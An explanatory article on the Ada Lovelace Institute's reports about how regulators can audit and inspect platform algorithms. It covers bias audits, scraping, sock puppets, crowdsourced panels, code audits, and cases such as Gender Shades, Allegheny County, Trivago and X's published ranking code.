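# The Ada Lovelace Institute's reports on how regulators can inspect algorithms

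## What the 2020 report means by audit, inspection and impact assessment

Companies and public bodies use algorithmic systems to choose which posts appear in a social media feed, which job applicants get an interview and which families a child welfare office investigates. An algorithmic system here means software that ranks, filters or decides, together with the data, people and procedures around it. Outsiders can rarely see how these systems work. By 2020 many policymakers and campaigners saw the "algorithm audit" as the remedy, though they did not all mean the same thing by it.

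In April 2020, two British organisations, the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK, published *Examining the Black Box*, a short report for policymakers. The Ada Lovelace Institute is a research institute that the Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, established in 2018 to make data and AI work for people and society. DataKind UK is a charity whose volunteers, mostly data scientists from industry, help other charities use data. The two organisations tried to settle the vocabulary by distinguishing four practices that then shared two names.

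On 6 August 2020 the Institute and Reset, an organisation that works on the governance of digital markets, then held a workshop where regulators, policymakers and researchers discussed how to inspect a social media platform's algorithms, with COVID-19 misinformation as the test case. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inspecting algorithms in social media platforms* (2020), the briefing that followed in November, set out the evidence and powers an inspector would need. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021), published in December 2021 with Aneesh Pappu as lead author, is narrower and describes six technical methods. The Institute had also planned workshops on pricing and competition and on equalities, according to SCL's *Ada Lovelace Institute report*, a trade press notice of the first report. However,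 the later publications on the Institute's project page concern only social media.

Pappu and colleagues based the 2021 report on published papers, technical documents and policy literature, and did not test any of the methods themselves. They read only legislation drafted in English, mostly British and European, and used the UK's draft Online Safety Bill as their running example. They left out methods for auditing bias because bias would probably fall outside the Bill and already had a larger literature.

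### Two meanings of "audit"

In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment. For example, researchers send employers identical applications under different names and compare the replies by the gender or ethnicity the names suggest. Computer scientists adapted this method to test computer systems. They choose a system's inputs, record its outputs and compare the results for different groups, usually without the owner's help or seeing any code. In finance and in ordinary speech, an audit is a comprehensive check of whether an organisation follows the rules, and the auditor expects to see the organisation's records.

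A minister who asks for an audit may therefore expect an accountant's comprehensive check, which the 2020 report calls a regulatory inspection, and receive an experiment, which it calls a bias audit. The difference matters most when the experiment finds no problem, because a system that treats men and women alike in one test may still discriminate by race or do some other harm the test didn't measure. DataKind UK's *Understanding the impact of algorithms* compares the experiment to a home COVID test, which is good at detecting a case but less good at ruling one out.

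People also used "impact assessment" in two ways. Some meant a study of a system's likely effects before anyone uses it (algorithmic risk assessment), and others meant a study of its actual effects afterwards (algorithmic impact evaluation).

| Approach | Who does it | When | Access | Older practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit: a narrow test of one hypothesis | Researchers, investigative journalists, data scientists | After deployment | Usually inputs and outputs only | Social science audit studies |
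| Regulatory inspection: a broad check against rules or norms | Regulators, auditing and compliance professionals | After deployment, potentially ongoing | Needs the operator's participation: data, documents, staff, sometimes code | Regulatory auditing in other fields, such as finance |
| Algorithmic risk assessment: a study of possible effects on society | The system's creators or commissioners | Before deployment, ideally with monitoring afterwards | Internal, including non-public details | Environmental and data protection impact assessments |
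| Algorithmic impact evaluation: a study of effects on users or a population | Researchers, policymakers | After deployment | Some data from the system, such as details of the people subject to it | Policy impact assessments |

### The four practices in use

The report's example of a bias audit is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. Buolamwini and Gebru assembled portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries, with a fair balance of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. In 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products were right between 87.9% and 93.7% of the time overall, but the error rate for darker-skinned women was 20.8% at Microsoft, 34.5% at Face++ and 34.7% at IBM. For lighter-skinned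 men, no product's error rate exceeded 0.8%. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution, which might have explained the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru repeated the comparison on the South African portraits alone and found the same pattern.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, which both the paper and the 2020 report write as percentages. IBM's rate fell by 17.7 points, from 34.7% to about 17%, or roughly half. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.37% and 22.50% for the same group. The contrast suggests that public naming led the named companies to improve, but nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos earlier, so it is unknown whether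 they improved less.

*Saving Face* (2020), a follow-up, found a limit to this kind of pressure. Amazon had by then also faced a public audit, and its gap in gender classification between the best- and worst-served groups was down to 0.50 points. Microsoft's gap was 0.25 points, while Clarifai, another supplier, still had a gap of 19.10. But large disparities remained on other tasks, which may mean that companies fix only what an auditor has publicly measured.

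The report's example of regulatory inspection is only a plan. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was drafting a framework for auditing AI, to guide both its own inspections and companies' internal checks. The framework covered governance, lawful and transparent processing, security and individual rights. Bias auditing was one of several techniques in it, along with staff training and records of how an organisation weighed competing aims. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK acknowledged that regulators had no developed method of inspection, and doubted that one method could work for both social media moderation and high-frequency trading.

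The main example of risk assessment is Canada, where a directive in force since April 2020 requires the senior officials responsible for automated decision systems to complete an online questionnaire. The questions cover the motives for the project, the stakes of the decisions, the vulnerability of the people affected and the type of technology. The answers produce a risk level, which determines what further requirements the officials must meet. In 2020 there was no published case study of the questionnaire in use.

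The longest dispute is over impact evaluation. In 2016 Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, began giving a computer-generated risk score to the staff who decide whether to investigate referrals to its child maltreatment hotline ("screen in") or not ("screen out"). The county hired Stanford University to evaluate the change, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, compared the periods before and after. (The 2020 report dates the work to 2018.) They counted a screen-in as accurate if investigators went on to take further action, and a screen-out as accurate if nobody referred the child again within two months. Screen-ins became moderately more accurate and screen-outs slightly less. The share of referrals investigated stopped declining, and there were no large or consistent differences by race or age.

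These measures are only indirect evidence. Further action reflects a decision by the agency, and a new referral reflects someone's decision to call; neither is a record of harm to a child. Allegheny County later stopped predicting re-referral because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, as its Department of Human Services explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Re-referral is a doubtful test of accuracy for the same reason. The evaluation also covered the policy changes that accompanied the score, according to the department's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), so it cannot isolate the software's effect. A second evaluation, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023), added longer-term outcomes,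 including later removals of children from their homes.

Race was the other point of dispute. NCCPR (2019), a campaign group critical of child welfare agencies, conceded that the tool had narrowed racial disparities in which cases the county opened, but objected to how it had done so. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (2023) summarises a later study by other researchers, which found that decisions based only on the tool's score would have been racially biased and that screeners reduced the bias by overriding the score. In April 2022 the county told the researchers who did that study that its own staff used a different dataset, and that an identifier for children in the researchers' dataset contained errors. They redid the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*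 (2022), and their main finding held.

### Cases that fit no single category

The scheme works well on its own examples but less well when the auditor, the method and the purpose do not match as expected.

*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) describes how algorithmic audits went from a research idea to a regulatory mandate. An early example is New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, which requires bias audits of certain automated hiring tools. An employer may use such a tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The auditor calculates the percentage of each sex and each racial or ethnic group that the tool selects, then divides it by the percentage for the group selected at the highest rate. If a tool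 passes 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio.

In substance this is a bias audit, as it measures one kind of harm from a tool's outputs. But it also has features of a regulatory inspection, since the auditor works for a client, often using the client's records, and the employer needs the result to comply with a rule. An employer can comply fully and still use a tool with a severe disparity. The law has also been easy to ignore. Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. Because employers judge for themselves whether their software falls under the law, a missing report does not prove a breach. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's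 auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

A regulator may also run a single test from outside a company. In 2017 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority published a study of price comparison websites that used mystery shoppers, which the 2021 report lists in its bibliography. The study resembles a regulatory inspection because a regulator commissioned it. Like a bias audit, it used a narrow method that needed no access to the companies' systems, though it was not about bias.

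The same difficulty arises for any narrow test of another harm, such as whether a platform recommends self-harm videos to a 13-year-old's account. In one passage, *Examining the Black Box* defines a bias audit as a test of "a particular hypothesis about a system", with racial bias only as an example. That definition would include such tests, but another passage limits the approach to assessing systems for bias. The name "bias audit" matches the narrower definition, which leaves many useful experiments without a name.

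The labels use inconsistent criteria. "Bias audit" names a harm and implies a method, "regulatory inspection" names a purpose and suggests who the auditor is, and the two kinds of impact assessment differ mainly in when they are done. In the Institute's later work, the categories overlapped and the terms changed. In 2020 the Institute listed scraping, fake user accounts and recruited volunteers as techniques for bias audits. A 2021 report that excluded bias audits included all three among its six methods for regulators. In August 2021, *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector*, by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership, used "technical audit" for the narrow input-output test, citing the 2020 report for the definition. Four months later the Institute used the same phrase for the technical part of a regulatory inspection, which can include reading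 a company's code.

These points don't defeat the 2020 report's argument. A policymaker who has read it will at least ask which kind of audit is on offer. But they also need to ask what the four terms don't specify, including what harm or rule the auditor is testing for, what evidence the auditor can see, and who can compel others to produce it.

### How ready the approaches were

The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK told policymakers that many of these approaches were not "ready to roll out". They rated bias auditing as limited in scope but more established than regulatory inspection, which they considered still emerging. Both forms of impact assessment had a long history in other fields, but little evidence supported their use on algorithms.

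The evidence on risk assessment that soon followed was mostly discouraging. The 2021 public-sector study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, AI Now Institute and Open Government Partnership drew on more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments. Most assessments were self-assessments by the agencies concerned, often unpublished, and did not substantially involve affected communities, although advocates had promised that they would give those communities a say.

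Research on systems already in use has made more progress, at least in child welfare. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment, compared investigation decisions made with and without access to a risk score, and found that access reduced unwarranted racial disparities among low-risk children. This is compatible with the Allegheny finding that the score alone would have been more biased than the screeners, because the experiment tested people and software together. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they used the scores. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, disregarded those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

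## Five ways to audit a platform from outside

Most of the six methods in the 2021 report come from a conference paper, *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014). It set out five ways for researchers to detect discrimination by internet platforms: reading the code, surveying users, scraping, sock puppets and crowdsourcing. It considered crowdsourcing the most promising. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, later reviewed 62 published audits. Thirty collected data directly from the platform, 16 used crowdsourcing, 12 used sock puppets, four examined code and three used "carrier puppets", fake users whose activity may change what real users see. Some audits used two methods. Bandy left out surveys and interviews because they study people's perceptions rather than an algorithm's behaviour.

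The Ada Lovelace Institute kept surveys as a method and separated API audits from scraping. An API is an interface through which one program can request data or actions from another, and Sandvig and Bandy had both counted its use as a form of scraping. The distinction is useful to a regulator because a scraper collects whatever a web page displays, while an API returns only what the company has chosen or been forced to provide.

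These methods have been used less on social media than the total of 62 audits Bandy reviewed suggests. Of those audits, 25 concerned search and only eight recommendations, and nearly half examined Google.

Only the code audit requires an auditor to read the platform's code. To compare the other five methods, we can use a question that an online safety regulator might well ask: does a video app recommend more self-harm content to 13-year-olds than to adults?

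### User surveys

A survey is the simplest method. The auditor decides which groups to compare, recruits enough people from each, asks them all the same questions and compares the answers. Here the auditor would ask 13-year-olds and adults how often self-harm videos appeared in their feeds last week.

At best, survey answers show that one group reports a problem more often than another, which may justify a closer look. In 2020 Ofcom, now the UK's online safety regulator, found that people named social media as one of their largest sources of COVID-19 misinformation. This finding was a good reason to investigate the platforms, but it didn't measure how much misinformation any of them carried.

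The main source of error is the people answering, who forget and feel pressure to give an acceptable answer. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% in surveys on other subjects where researchers could compare what people said with what they had done. Answers about whether someone voted are notoriously unreliable. A child may prefer to say nothing about self-harm. If adults answer more frankly, the survey could hide or even reverse a real difference between children and adults.

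A regulator's advantage here is mostly that it can pay for a sample large and varied enough to include the relevant groups, which a university team often can't afford.

### Scraping

In a scraping audit, the auditor writes a program that loads the platform's pages, extracts the relevant items from their code and saves them. The auditor then adds any labels the pages lack, such as whether a video concerns self-harm, and counts the items. The auditor can then report what the platform displayed, such as the percentage of results for a search term that were harmful.

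Hannák and colleagues (2017) scraped TaskRabbit and Fiverr, two websites where customers hire freelance workers. They collected workers' profiles, ratings, reviews and positions in the search results, and labelled each worker's gender and race by hand. They used regression to test whether gender or race was associated with a worker's rating or position. Bandy reports that workers the researchers perceived as Black tended to appear lower in the search results than those they perceived as white.

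However, the researchers couldn't get data on location. The Ada Lovelace Institute explains that customers may reasonably prefer someone who lives nearby, and that in a segregated city distance is correlated with race. A website that ranked workers partly by distance might therefore produce the same pattern as one that ranked them by race. Collecting more profiles of the same kind would not remove this omitted-variable bias.

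Scraping can show that two things are correlated, but not that the algorithm caused the correlation, because the auditor hasn't changed anything to see what happens. The page also results from recommendation, moderation and human review together, and scraping can't separate their effects.

Scraping has a more basic problem for the self-harm question, because a scraper typically collects only what the app shows to a logged-out visitor or a single account. It could count the self-harm videos that a given search returns, but it would not capture the feeds of the two age groups. Even a harmless change to a page's layout can also stop a scraper working.

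A regulator with explicit powers to scrape would not have to worry about the platform's terms of service. The Institute also considered a rule to make platforms easier to scrape, but saw two drawbacks. Platforms would have to check whether every design change broke other people's scraping tools, and anyone could harvest users' personal data. Clearview AI, for instance, trained its facial recognition software on pictures scraped from social media.

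### API audits

In an API audit, the auditor obtains a key, which identifies them and what they may see, then writes a program that requests the data and stores the replies. This avoids the fragile step of reading web pages. The audit supports the same kind of conclusions as scraping, but the data are cleaner and may include things that no page displays, such as the missing locations in the TaskRabbit study.

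The weakness of an API audit is that the platform designs the API, and an independent auditor who relies on public access can suddenly lose it. The Institute's only completed example is *Gender Shades* and its follow-up, which tested facial analysis products rather than a social media feed. For a social media API, the Institute used the example of Twitter, which in 2021 offered outside developers several levels of access. Twitter, now called X, ended free access for researchers in 2023.

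The Institute therefore proposed an API that only Ofcom could use, with keys issued by the platform. Ofcom could request the recommendations shown to a sample of real users. The platform would remove the users' identities but keep relevant characteristics such as age. This would give the best descriptive answer to the self-harm question. Ofcom could draw thousands of accounts from each age group, label the recommended videos and compare the share about self-harm. The ages would still come from the platform's records, which are wrong for any child who signed up with a false date of birth.

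Ofcom would also need to know that the API returned what users saw. A platform could supply inaccurate data by mistake or on purpose, and Ofcom might not be able to tell from the data alone. The Institute suggests checking the API's data against scraped pages, or giving the regulator direct access to the APIs the website itself uses.

The first check is difficult if the platform has removed users' identities, because Ofcom then can't match a record to a particular person's screen. It would need accounts it could identify, belonging to volunteers or created for the purpose, and would have to record their feeds while requesting the same accounts' data through the API. Even then, a platform that recognised the test accounts could treat them differently, so the safest check would use accounts the platform couldn't pick out in advance.

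### Sock puppets

A sock puppet is a program that poses as a user. The auditor gives each sock puppet an account with chosen characteristics and a viewing history, and runs it on the platform while another program records what appears. The auditor then labels the content and compares what different groups of accounts were shown.

This method is closer to an experiment than the previous ones, because the auditor controls how the accounts differ. Suppose half the accounts give a 13-year-old's date of birth and half give an adult's. All of them follow the same script, and the auditor allocates devices, internet addresses and starting times at random. If the accounts with the child's date of birth then receive more self-harm videos on average, and the gap is too large to be due to chance, the stated age caused it. The auditor still won't know which part of the platform was responsible.

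An invented example shows how precise such a result would be. An auditor runs 100 accounts in each age group and records 500 videos on each. Self-harm videos make up an average of 6% of the feed on child accounts and 4% on adult accounts. Within each group, the standard deviation across accounts is 5 percentage points.

The difference is 2 points. Its standard error, a measure of how far chance is likely to move the result, is √(5²/100 + 5²/100), or about 0.7 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from roughly 0.6 to 3.4 points. The child accounts probably receive more, but the difference could be small or large.

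Videos in the same feed are not independent observations, because the app chooses each one partly from what the account watched before. An auditor who treated all 100,000 videos as independent would get a standard error of about 0.14 points and an interval of roughly 1.7 to 2.3, which overstates the precision fivefold. For the same reason, adding accounts would improve the precision, but recording ten times as many videos per account would barely improve it.

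A recent audit of TikTok has this problem in an extreme form. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues, 2026) tested compliance with the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which prohibits platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling. In December 2025 the researchers ran pairs of accounts from German internet addresses, one aged 16 or 17 and the other 20 or 21. Each pair had one interest: beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. The researchers spent a day establishing that interest on the accounts, then ran them for an hour a day for ten days, watching, liking and saving videos on the topic and skipping the rest.

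The researchers excluded the politics pair because their software labelled its videos poorly. The other six accounts received 7,095 videos, and the software classified 1,346 of them as advertising. Two researchers checked a sample of 113 videos and agreed with the software on the type of advertising in about nine cases out of ten.

Solarova and colleagues found no consistent profiling of minors in the ads TikTok is paid to show. But promotional videos by creators and brands closely matched the minors' interests. These videos were mostly unlabelled and fall outside the law's definition of an advertisement. The share that matched a minor's interest was 84 to 93 percentage points higher than the share on the same topic shown to other minors. For paid ads shown to adults, the gap was 10 to 16 points.

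That comparison changes both the age group and the kind of advertising. Among creators' and brands' promotions alone, 92% of those shown to the minor in the beauty pair matched the account's interest, compared with 64% of those shown to the adult. The figures were 89% and 92% in the fitness pair, and 93% and 88% in the gaming pair. So the audit is good evidence that TikTok tailors promotional videos to minors' interests, but little evidence that it does so more for minors than for adults. Some tailoring was to be expected, since the accounts had liked every video on their topic.

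The audit's statistical tests treat each ad as independent, although it used only one account for each combination of age and interest. Gaps of more than 80 points probably don't depend on that assumption, but smaller or less regular differences might. In the fitness pair, the adult account received 301 paid ads and the minor account none, while in the beauty pair the minor account received 21 and the adult account six. With only one account of each kind, it's impossible to tell whether beauty is a real exception or the result of chance.

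Adding more sock-puppet accounts would not make them more like real children. Solarova and colleagues gave each account a single interest and signalled its age only through the date of birth, whereas a real teenager has several interests and a longer history. Their audit also used TikTok's desktop website. An auditor can make the script more realistic by having the "children" behave differently from the "adults", but then the comparison no longer isolates the effect of age.

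Puppets may also alter the system they are measuring, though the Ada Lovelace Institute considers this risk almost negligible on a large platform. A more serious difficulty is that platforms infer users' characteristics from their behaviour, so an auditor can't be sure that the platform has classified a puppet as a 13-year-old. The Institute suggests that Ofcom encourage platforms to let auditors choose the inferred characteristics of a simulated profile. Without that access, an outside researcher has to build the profile by trial and error while trying not to get banned.

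### Crowd-sourced audits

A crowd-sourced audit uses people instead of programs to collect data from a platform. The auditor recruits a panel and asks members about their age and other characteristics. Members then report what the platform shows them or install software that records it. After removing private information, the auditor compares what the platform showed different groups.

The best-known example in the 2021 report is Citizen Browser, a project by the American news organisation The Markup. The Markup paid more than 2,000 people in the United States to install a desktop browser that recorded what Facebook and YouTube showed them. It then published a tool that compared how often news posts reached different groups, such as women and men, or Trump and Biden voters. Citizen Browser's developers had to keep rewriting the software as Facebook's pages changed, and there were concerns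 that some of the changes made recording harder.

This method gives the best evidence of what real people see. With a representative panel, an auditor could show that 13-year-olds received more self-harm videos than adults, but not that the app treated them differently because of their age, since 13-year-olds also have different friends, search for different things and linger on different videos. The Markup gave the same warning about Facebook. This may not matter for some legal duties, because a regulator checking whether children see too much harmful content first needs an accurate count and can look for the cause later.

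Bandy is more optimistic, writing that crowd-sourced audits "can even allow for some causal inferences". The disagreement is partly about design. Citizen Browser recorded whatever its participants did, while Sandvig and colleagues had imagined hired testers carrying out set tasks. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (Juneja, Bhuiyan and Mitra, 2023) came closer to what Sandvig and colleagues had imagined in its audit of election misinformation on YouTube. Its 99 participants installed a Chrome extension that ran the same 88 searches and started from the same 45 videos on every computer. The extension collected results from both the participant's own account and a private window without the account's history.

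Comparing the two windows shows how much YouTube personalizes its output. Search results hardly differed, but the sequence of videos YouTube queued next differed a great deal. Even with this design, a comparison of teenagers with adults would be weaker, because researchers can't assign age at random.

Panels can also be unrepresentative. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, point out that people who do small paid tasks online may not resemble a platform's users. The Ada Lovelace Institute added that the method had only been shown to work on desktop computers, which would skew the results for any app that people mainly use on their phones. That limit applied to the tools of 2021. The method itself can cover phones, because users can report what they see by hand and a platform can record a feed on any device. But in 2023, Juneja and colleagues still relied on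 a desktop browser.

Regulators can afford better panels, including panels of children, though they would need to handle the data very carefully. The Institute also suggested that a regulator could order a platform to run the audit itself, using the records of users who had agreed to take part. This would not require recording software but, as with the reserved API, the regulator would need some assurance that the company was reporting accurately.

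### US law on scraping and fake accounts

The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that many prominent platforms' terms of service forbid both automated data collection and test accounts. In the United States, researchers feared that breaking those terms might be a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits unauthorised access to computers. In 2014, one of Sandvig's co-authors had recently received legal advice that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Crowdsourcing looked safer, though Sandvig and colleagues thought it absurd that the law might punish someone for using a program to imitate a user but not for hiring people to do the same task.

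The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that US courts had since removed this obstacle for both scraping and sock puppets, but neither of the two cases it relied on fully supports that claim.

Christian Sandvig was the lead plaintiff in *Sandvig v. Barr*, which concerned researchers' plans to test websites for discrimination by giving them false information. In March 2020 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that merely breaking a consumer website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The court did not decide whether the Constitution protects such research. In the ACLU of D.C.'s summary of the case, the researchers' lawyers called the decision "just one judge's opinion" and noted that no order prevented the government from prosecuting their clients.

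In the second case, *Van Buren v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court held in June 2021 that the Act does not cover someone who is entitled to use a computer system but uses it for an improper purpose. The Institute cited a press release, *Statement on Supreme Court Decision Removing Hurdles to Online Civil Rights Testing*, in which the ACLU interpreted the ruling to mean that breaking a website's terms is not enough to create liability under the Act. The American Constitution Society's *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* is more cautious. Its author thought researchers had less to fear than before, but that it was unclear whether terms of service or a cease-and-desist letter could still make access unauthorised.

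The Supreme Court did not rule on scraping itself either. It sent *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a case about scraping a public website, back to a lower court for reconsideration, according to The Media Institute's *Narrow Interpretation of Computer Fraud Law Would Have Chilling Effect* (2021). Website owners can also sue to enforce their terms, as the consultancy DisputeSoft points out. The two rulings made prosecution much less likely, but a researcher who scrapes a platform or creates fake accounts may still be sued.

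European researchers may have a stronger legal position. Solarova and colleagues acknowledged that their TikTok accounts may have broken the platform's terms, but argued that Article 40(12) of the DSA permits this for research on systemic risks.

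## What a regulator needs to see inside a company, and the powers to see it

The outside methods record what a platform shows people but reveal little about how it chose what to show. To learn that, an auditor needs material from inside the company, most obviously the code. In a code audit, the auditor reads the software, runs it on chosen inputs, or does both.

### Why the Institute doubted code audits

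The Ada Lovelace Institute gave several reasons in 2021 to expect little from reading a platform's code. A large platform runs on so much code that individual engineers rarely understand how all of it works. Harm is also rarely written into the code, and comes instead from the code, the data and the users together. An app can recommend self-harm videos to teenagers without any line of code telling it to, because it predicts which videos each person will keep watching based on what millions of people watched before. An auditor who reads the code will therefore learn mostly what the designers wanted the system to do, such as maximise viewing time, and could learn about as much by interviewing them.

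The Institute therefore suggested that Ofcom concentrate on pseudocode, a step-by-step description in ordinary language of what the code does. For a video feed, it might read: collect 1,000 recent videos, remove any that moderators have blocked, predict how long this user would watch each one, and show the highest predictions first. Ofcom could then see that the app ranks videos by predicted viewing time and does not directly use the user's age.

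But the company writes the pseudocode, and the Institute acknowledged that a regulator can't tell from pseudocode alone whether it is accurate, and may need the code to check it. Pseudocode and interviews can replace the code only if the company expects that someone may compare them with it, so a regulator needs the power to read code even if it rarely uses it.

The 2021 report also contradicts itself about causes. One heading reads "Code audits identify problematic behaviours but not causes". According to the text below it, a regulator can find a problem without the code but needs a code audit to find the cause, and even that may not be enough. The text is more accurate than the heading, though its accuracy depends on what "cause" means. A sock-puppet experiment can show that stating an age of 13 causes an account to receive more self-harm videos. To find which part of the software responds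 to the age, an auditor has to inspect the software itself.

The Institute had few examples of code audits to draw on, and such audits have remained rare. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a 2025 review of 176 studies, which found that only one examined source code directly. The Institute cited two court cases, and their full records provide a better test of its argument than its short summaries of them.

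### A hidden function in DNA software

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool to interpret mixtures of several people's DNA, and used it in about 1,350 criminal investigations between 2011 and 2017. The program calculates a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the DNA evidence if the suspect contributed to the mixture divided by its probability if the suspect did not. A ratio above 1 counts against the suspect. The program calculates a ratio for each of 15 locations in the genome and multiplies the ratios together.

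For years the office refused to let defence experts see the code, until a federal judge ordered it to in 2016. The experts found a function that the office had never disclosed. Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* that the function discarded a location if the frequencies of the genetic variants found there added up to 97% or more in any of four reference populations. It did this whether the evidence at that location helped the prosecution or the defence. This contradicted sworn testimony and published descriptions of the method.

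Matthews and colleagues ran the program with the function on and off. The function discarded data in 104 of the 439 mixtures that the office had used to validate the program. They also tested 40 of those mixtures against 700 people who had contributed no DNA, making 28,000 comparisons. In 115 of these, the function changed the verbal label for the strength of the evidence, such as "moderate" or "strong".

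In their abstract, Matthews and colleagues concluded that the function skewed results towards falsely including innocent people. The labels don't show this skew, since the paper's table has 43 changes towards inclusion and 73 away from it. These add up to 116, though the paper's text gives 115. The labels use only the lowest of four ratios for each comparison, so there may be a skew in the others. A single change could still matter for an individual defendant.

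The case is a counterexample to the claim that an auditor is unlikely to find a problematic line of code. It also shows the danger of relying on a developer's description, since the office's descriptions left the function out. But this program did one narrow job, unlike a social media platform, and reading the code revealed only that the function existed and what it could do. Measuring the function's effect required running the program on data.

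### Trivago's formula and its results

In 2018 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued the hotel comparison site Trivago. For each hotel, Trivago displayed one booking site's offer more prominently than the rest, and the ACCC alleged that this misled customers into thinking that offer was the cheapest or otherwise the best.

According to the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V.* (2020), each side hired a computer scientist. The experts had source code, pseudocode, written descriptions, and data for three dates and four cities. They agreed that Trivago's software scored each offer using the room price, the fee the booking site would pay Trivago for each click, and several other inputs, then highlighted the offer with the highest score. They also agreed that the room price affected the score most.

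The two experts disagreed about what decided the winning offer. The ACCC's expert trained a model to predict which offers had won. In that model, the fee had a relative importance of 52.9% to 59.2% and the price only 0.7% to 1.0%. Trivago's expert varied the prices and fees and recalculated the winners, which gave 45.5% to 60.0% for price and 33.8% to 44.8% for the fee.

Both could be right. Booking sites often offered a room at nearly the same price, perhaps because a much more expensive offer had little chance of winning, and when prices were similar, the fee decided which offer won. The judge held that the two methods addressed different questions and did not choose between them. Even by Trivago's method, the fee mattered a great deal, and the experts agreed that a more expensive offer had beaten a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. In about 12% of listings, the winning offer cost over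 10% more than the cheapest. The court found that Trivago had misled consumers, and Trivago lost its appeal, according to the ACCC's *trivago loses appeal after misleading consumers over hotel ads*.

This case supports the Institute's point that harm emerges when a system is in use. Accurate pseudocode would have shown that price counted most in the formula, but that was a poor guide to the results. The experts needed the actual offers and fees to see what the formula did.

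The judge also refused to accept a description from Trivago that nobody could check. Trivago adjusted the fees partly according to a "landing page score", which it had told booking sites measured the quality of their web pages. Neither expert could examine how Trivago calculated the score, and no one from Trivago testified.

### What X published and what it left out

X, formerly Twitter, published much of the code for its recommendation system in 2023 and a major update in September 2025. Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines, in an audit released in November 2026. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back through the code until they reached an explanation or something X had not published.

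The general process is visible. The system gathers about 1,700 posts for a user, predicts how likely the user is to like, share, reply to or otherwise engage with each one, and calculates a score:

score = (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ) × adjustments

Each p is the predicted probability of one kind of engagement, and each w is the weight X gives to it. One adjustment multiplies the score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the author, and another does the same if the post is a reply. A reply from someone the user doesn't follow therefore keeps about 56% of its score, unless X has changed these default settings.

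However, X did not publish the model that predicts the probabilities, and all 30 weights in the published code are set to zero. X keeps the real values elsewhere, so an outsider can't tell whether it rewards replies more than likes, or by how much. The Institute had expected code to reveal at least what the designers wanted, but in this system much of that is in the weights.

The weights are one of 13 gaps that Bekavac and Mayer list. Another concerns Grok, X's language model, which can label posts as spam, as low quality or as politically left, right or neutral. X did not publish Grok's instructions or the definitions of the labels.

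The audit still found that the 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for users who followed them and by two for everyone else. The 2025 system no longer does this, but it still passes the author's checkmark status to the ranking model, and the effect is unknown. According to a comment in the code, the political labels don't affect recommendations, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release to contradict this. But the software can record how many left, right and neutral posts each user receives if X turns on a setting that is off by default.

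Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the 2025 system never runs. An auditor who did not check whether the code was still in use could have reported on mechanisms that X had abandoned. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In January 2026 X published a separate, rewritten version, which Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse because they had already begun and X's help pages still referred to the older one.

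### What AI tools change

Bekavac and Mayer used Anthropic's Claude Opus models to find definitions and trace references across files, then verified every claim about the code themselves. Their work weakens the argument that the code is too large to inspect, since there were only two of them. An auditor with such tools only has to ask good questions and check the answers, not understand the whole codebase. Bekavac and Mayer still thought it unrealistic to cover all of a system this large.

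Reading code faster doesn't help a regulator find harm that emerges in use. The code X published contains neither the 30 weights nor how users respond to the feed, so an AI model couldn't find them even by reading every line. If a regulator also had the settings, models and data, AI tools could help it run the system on thousands of test cases, so better tools make access to all three more valuable.

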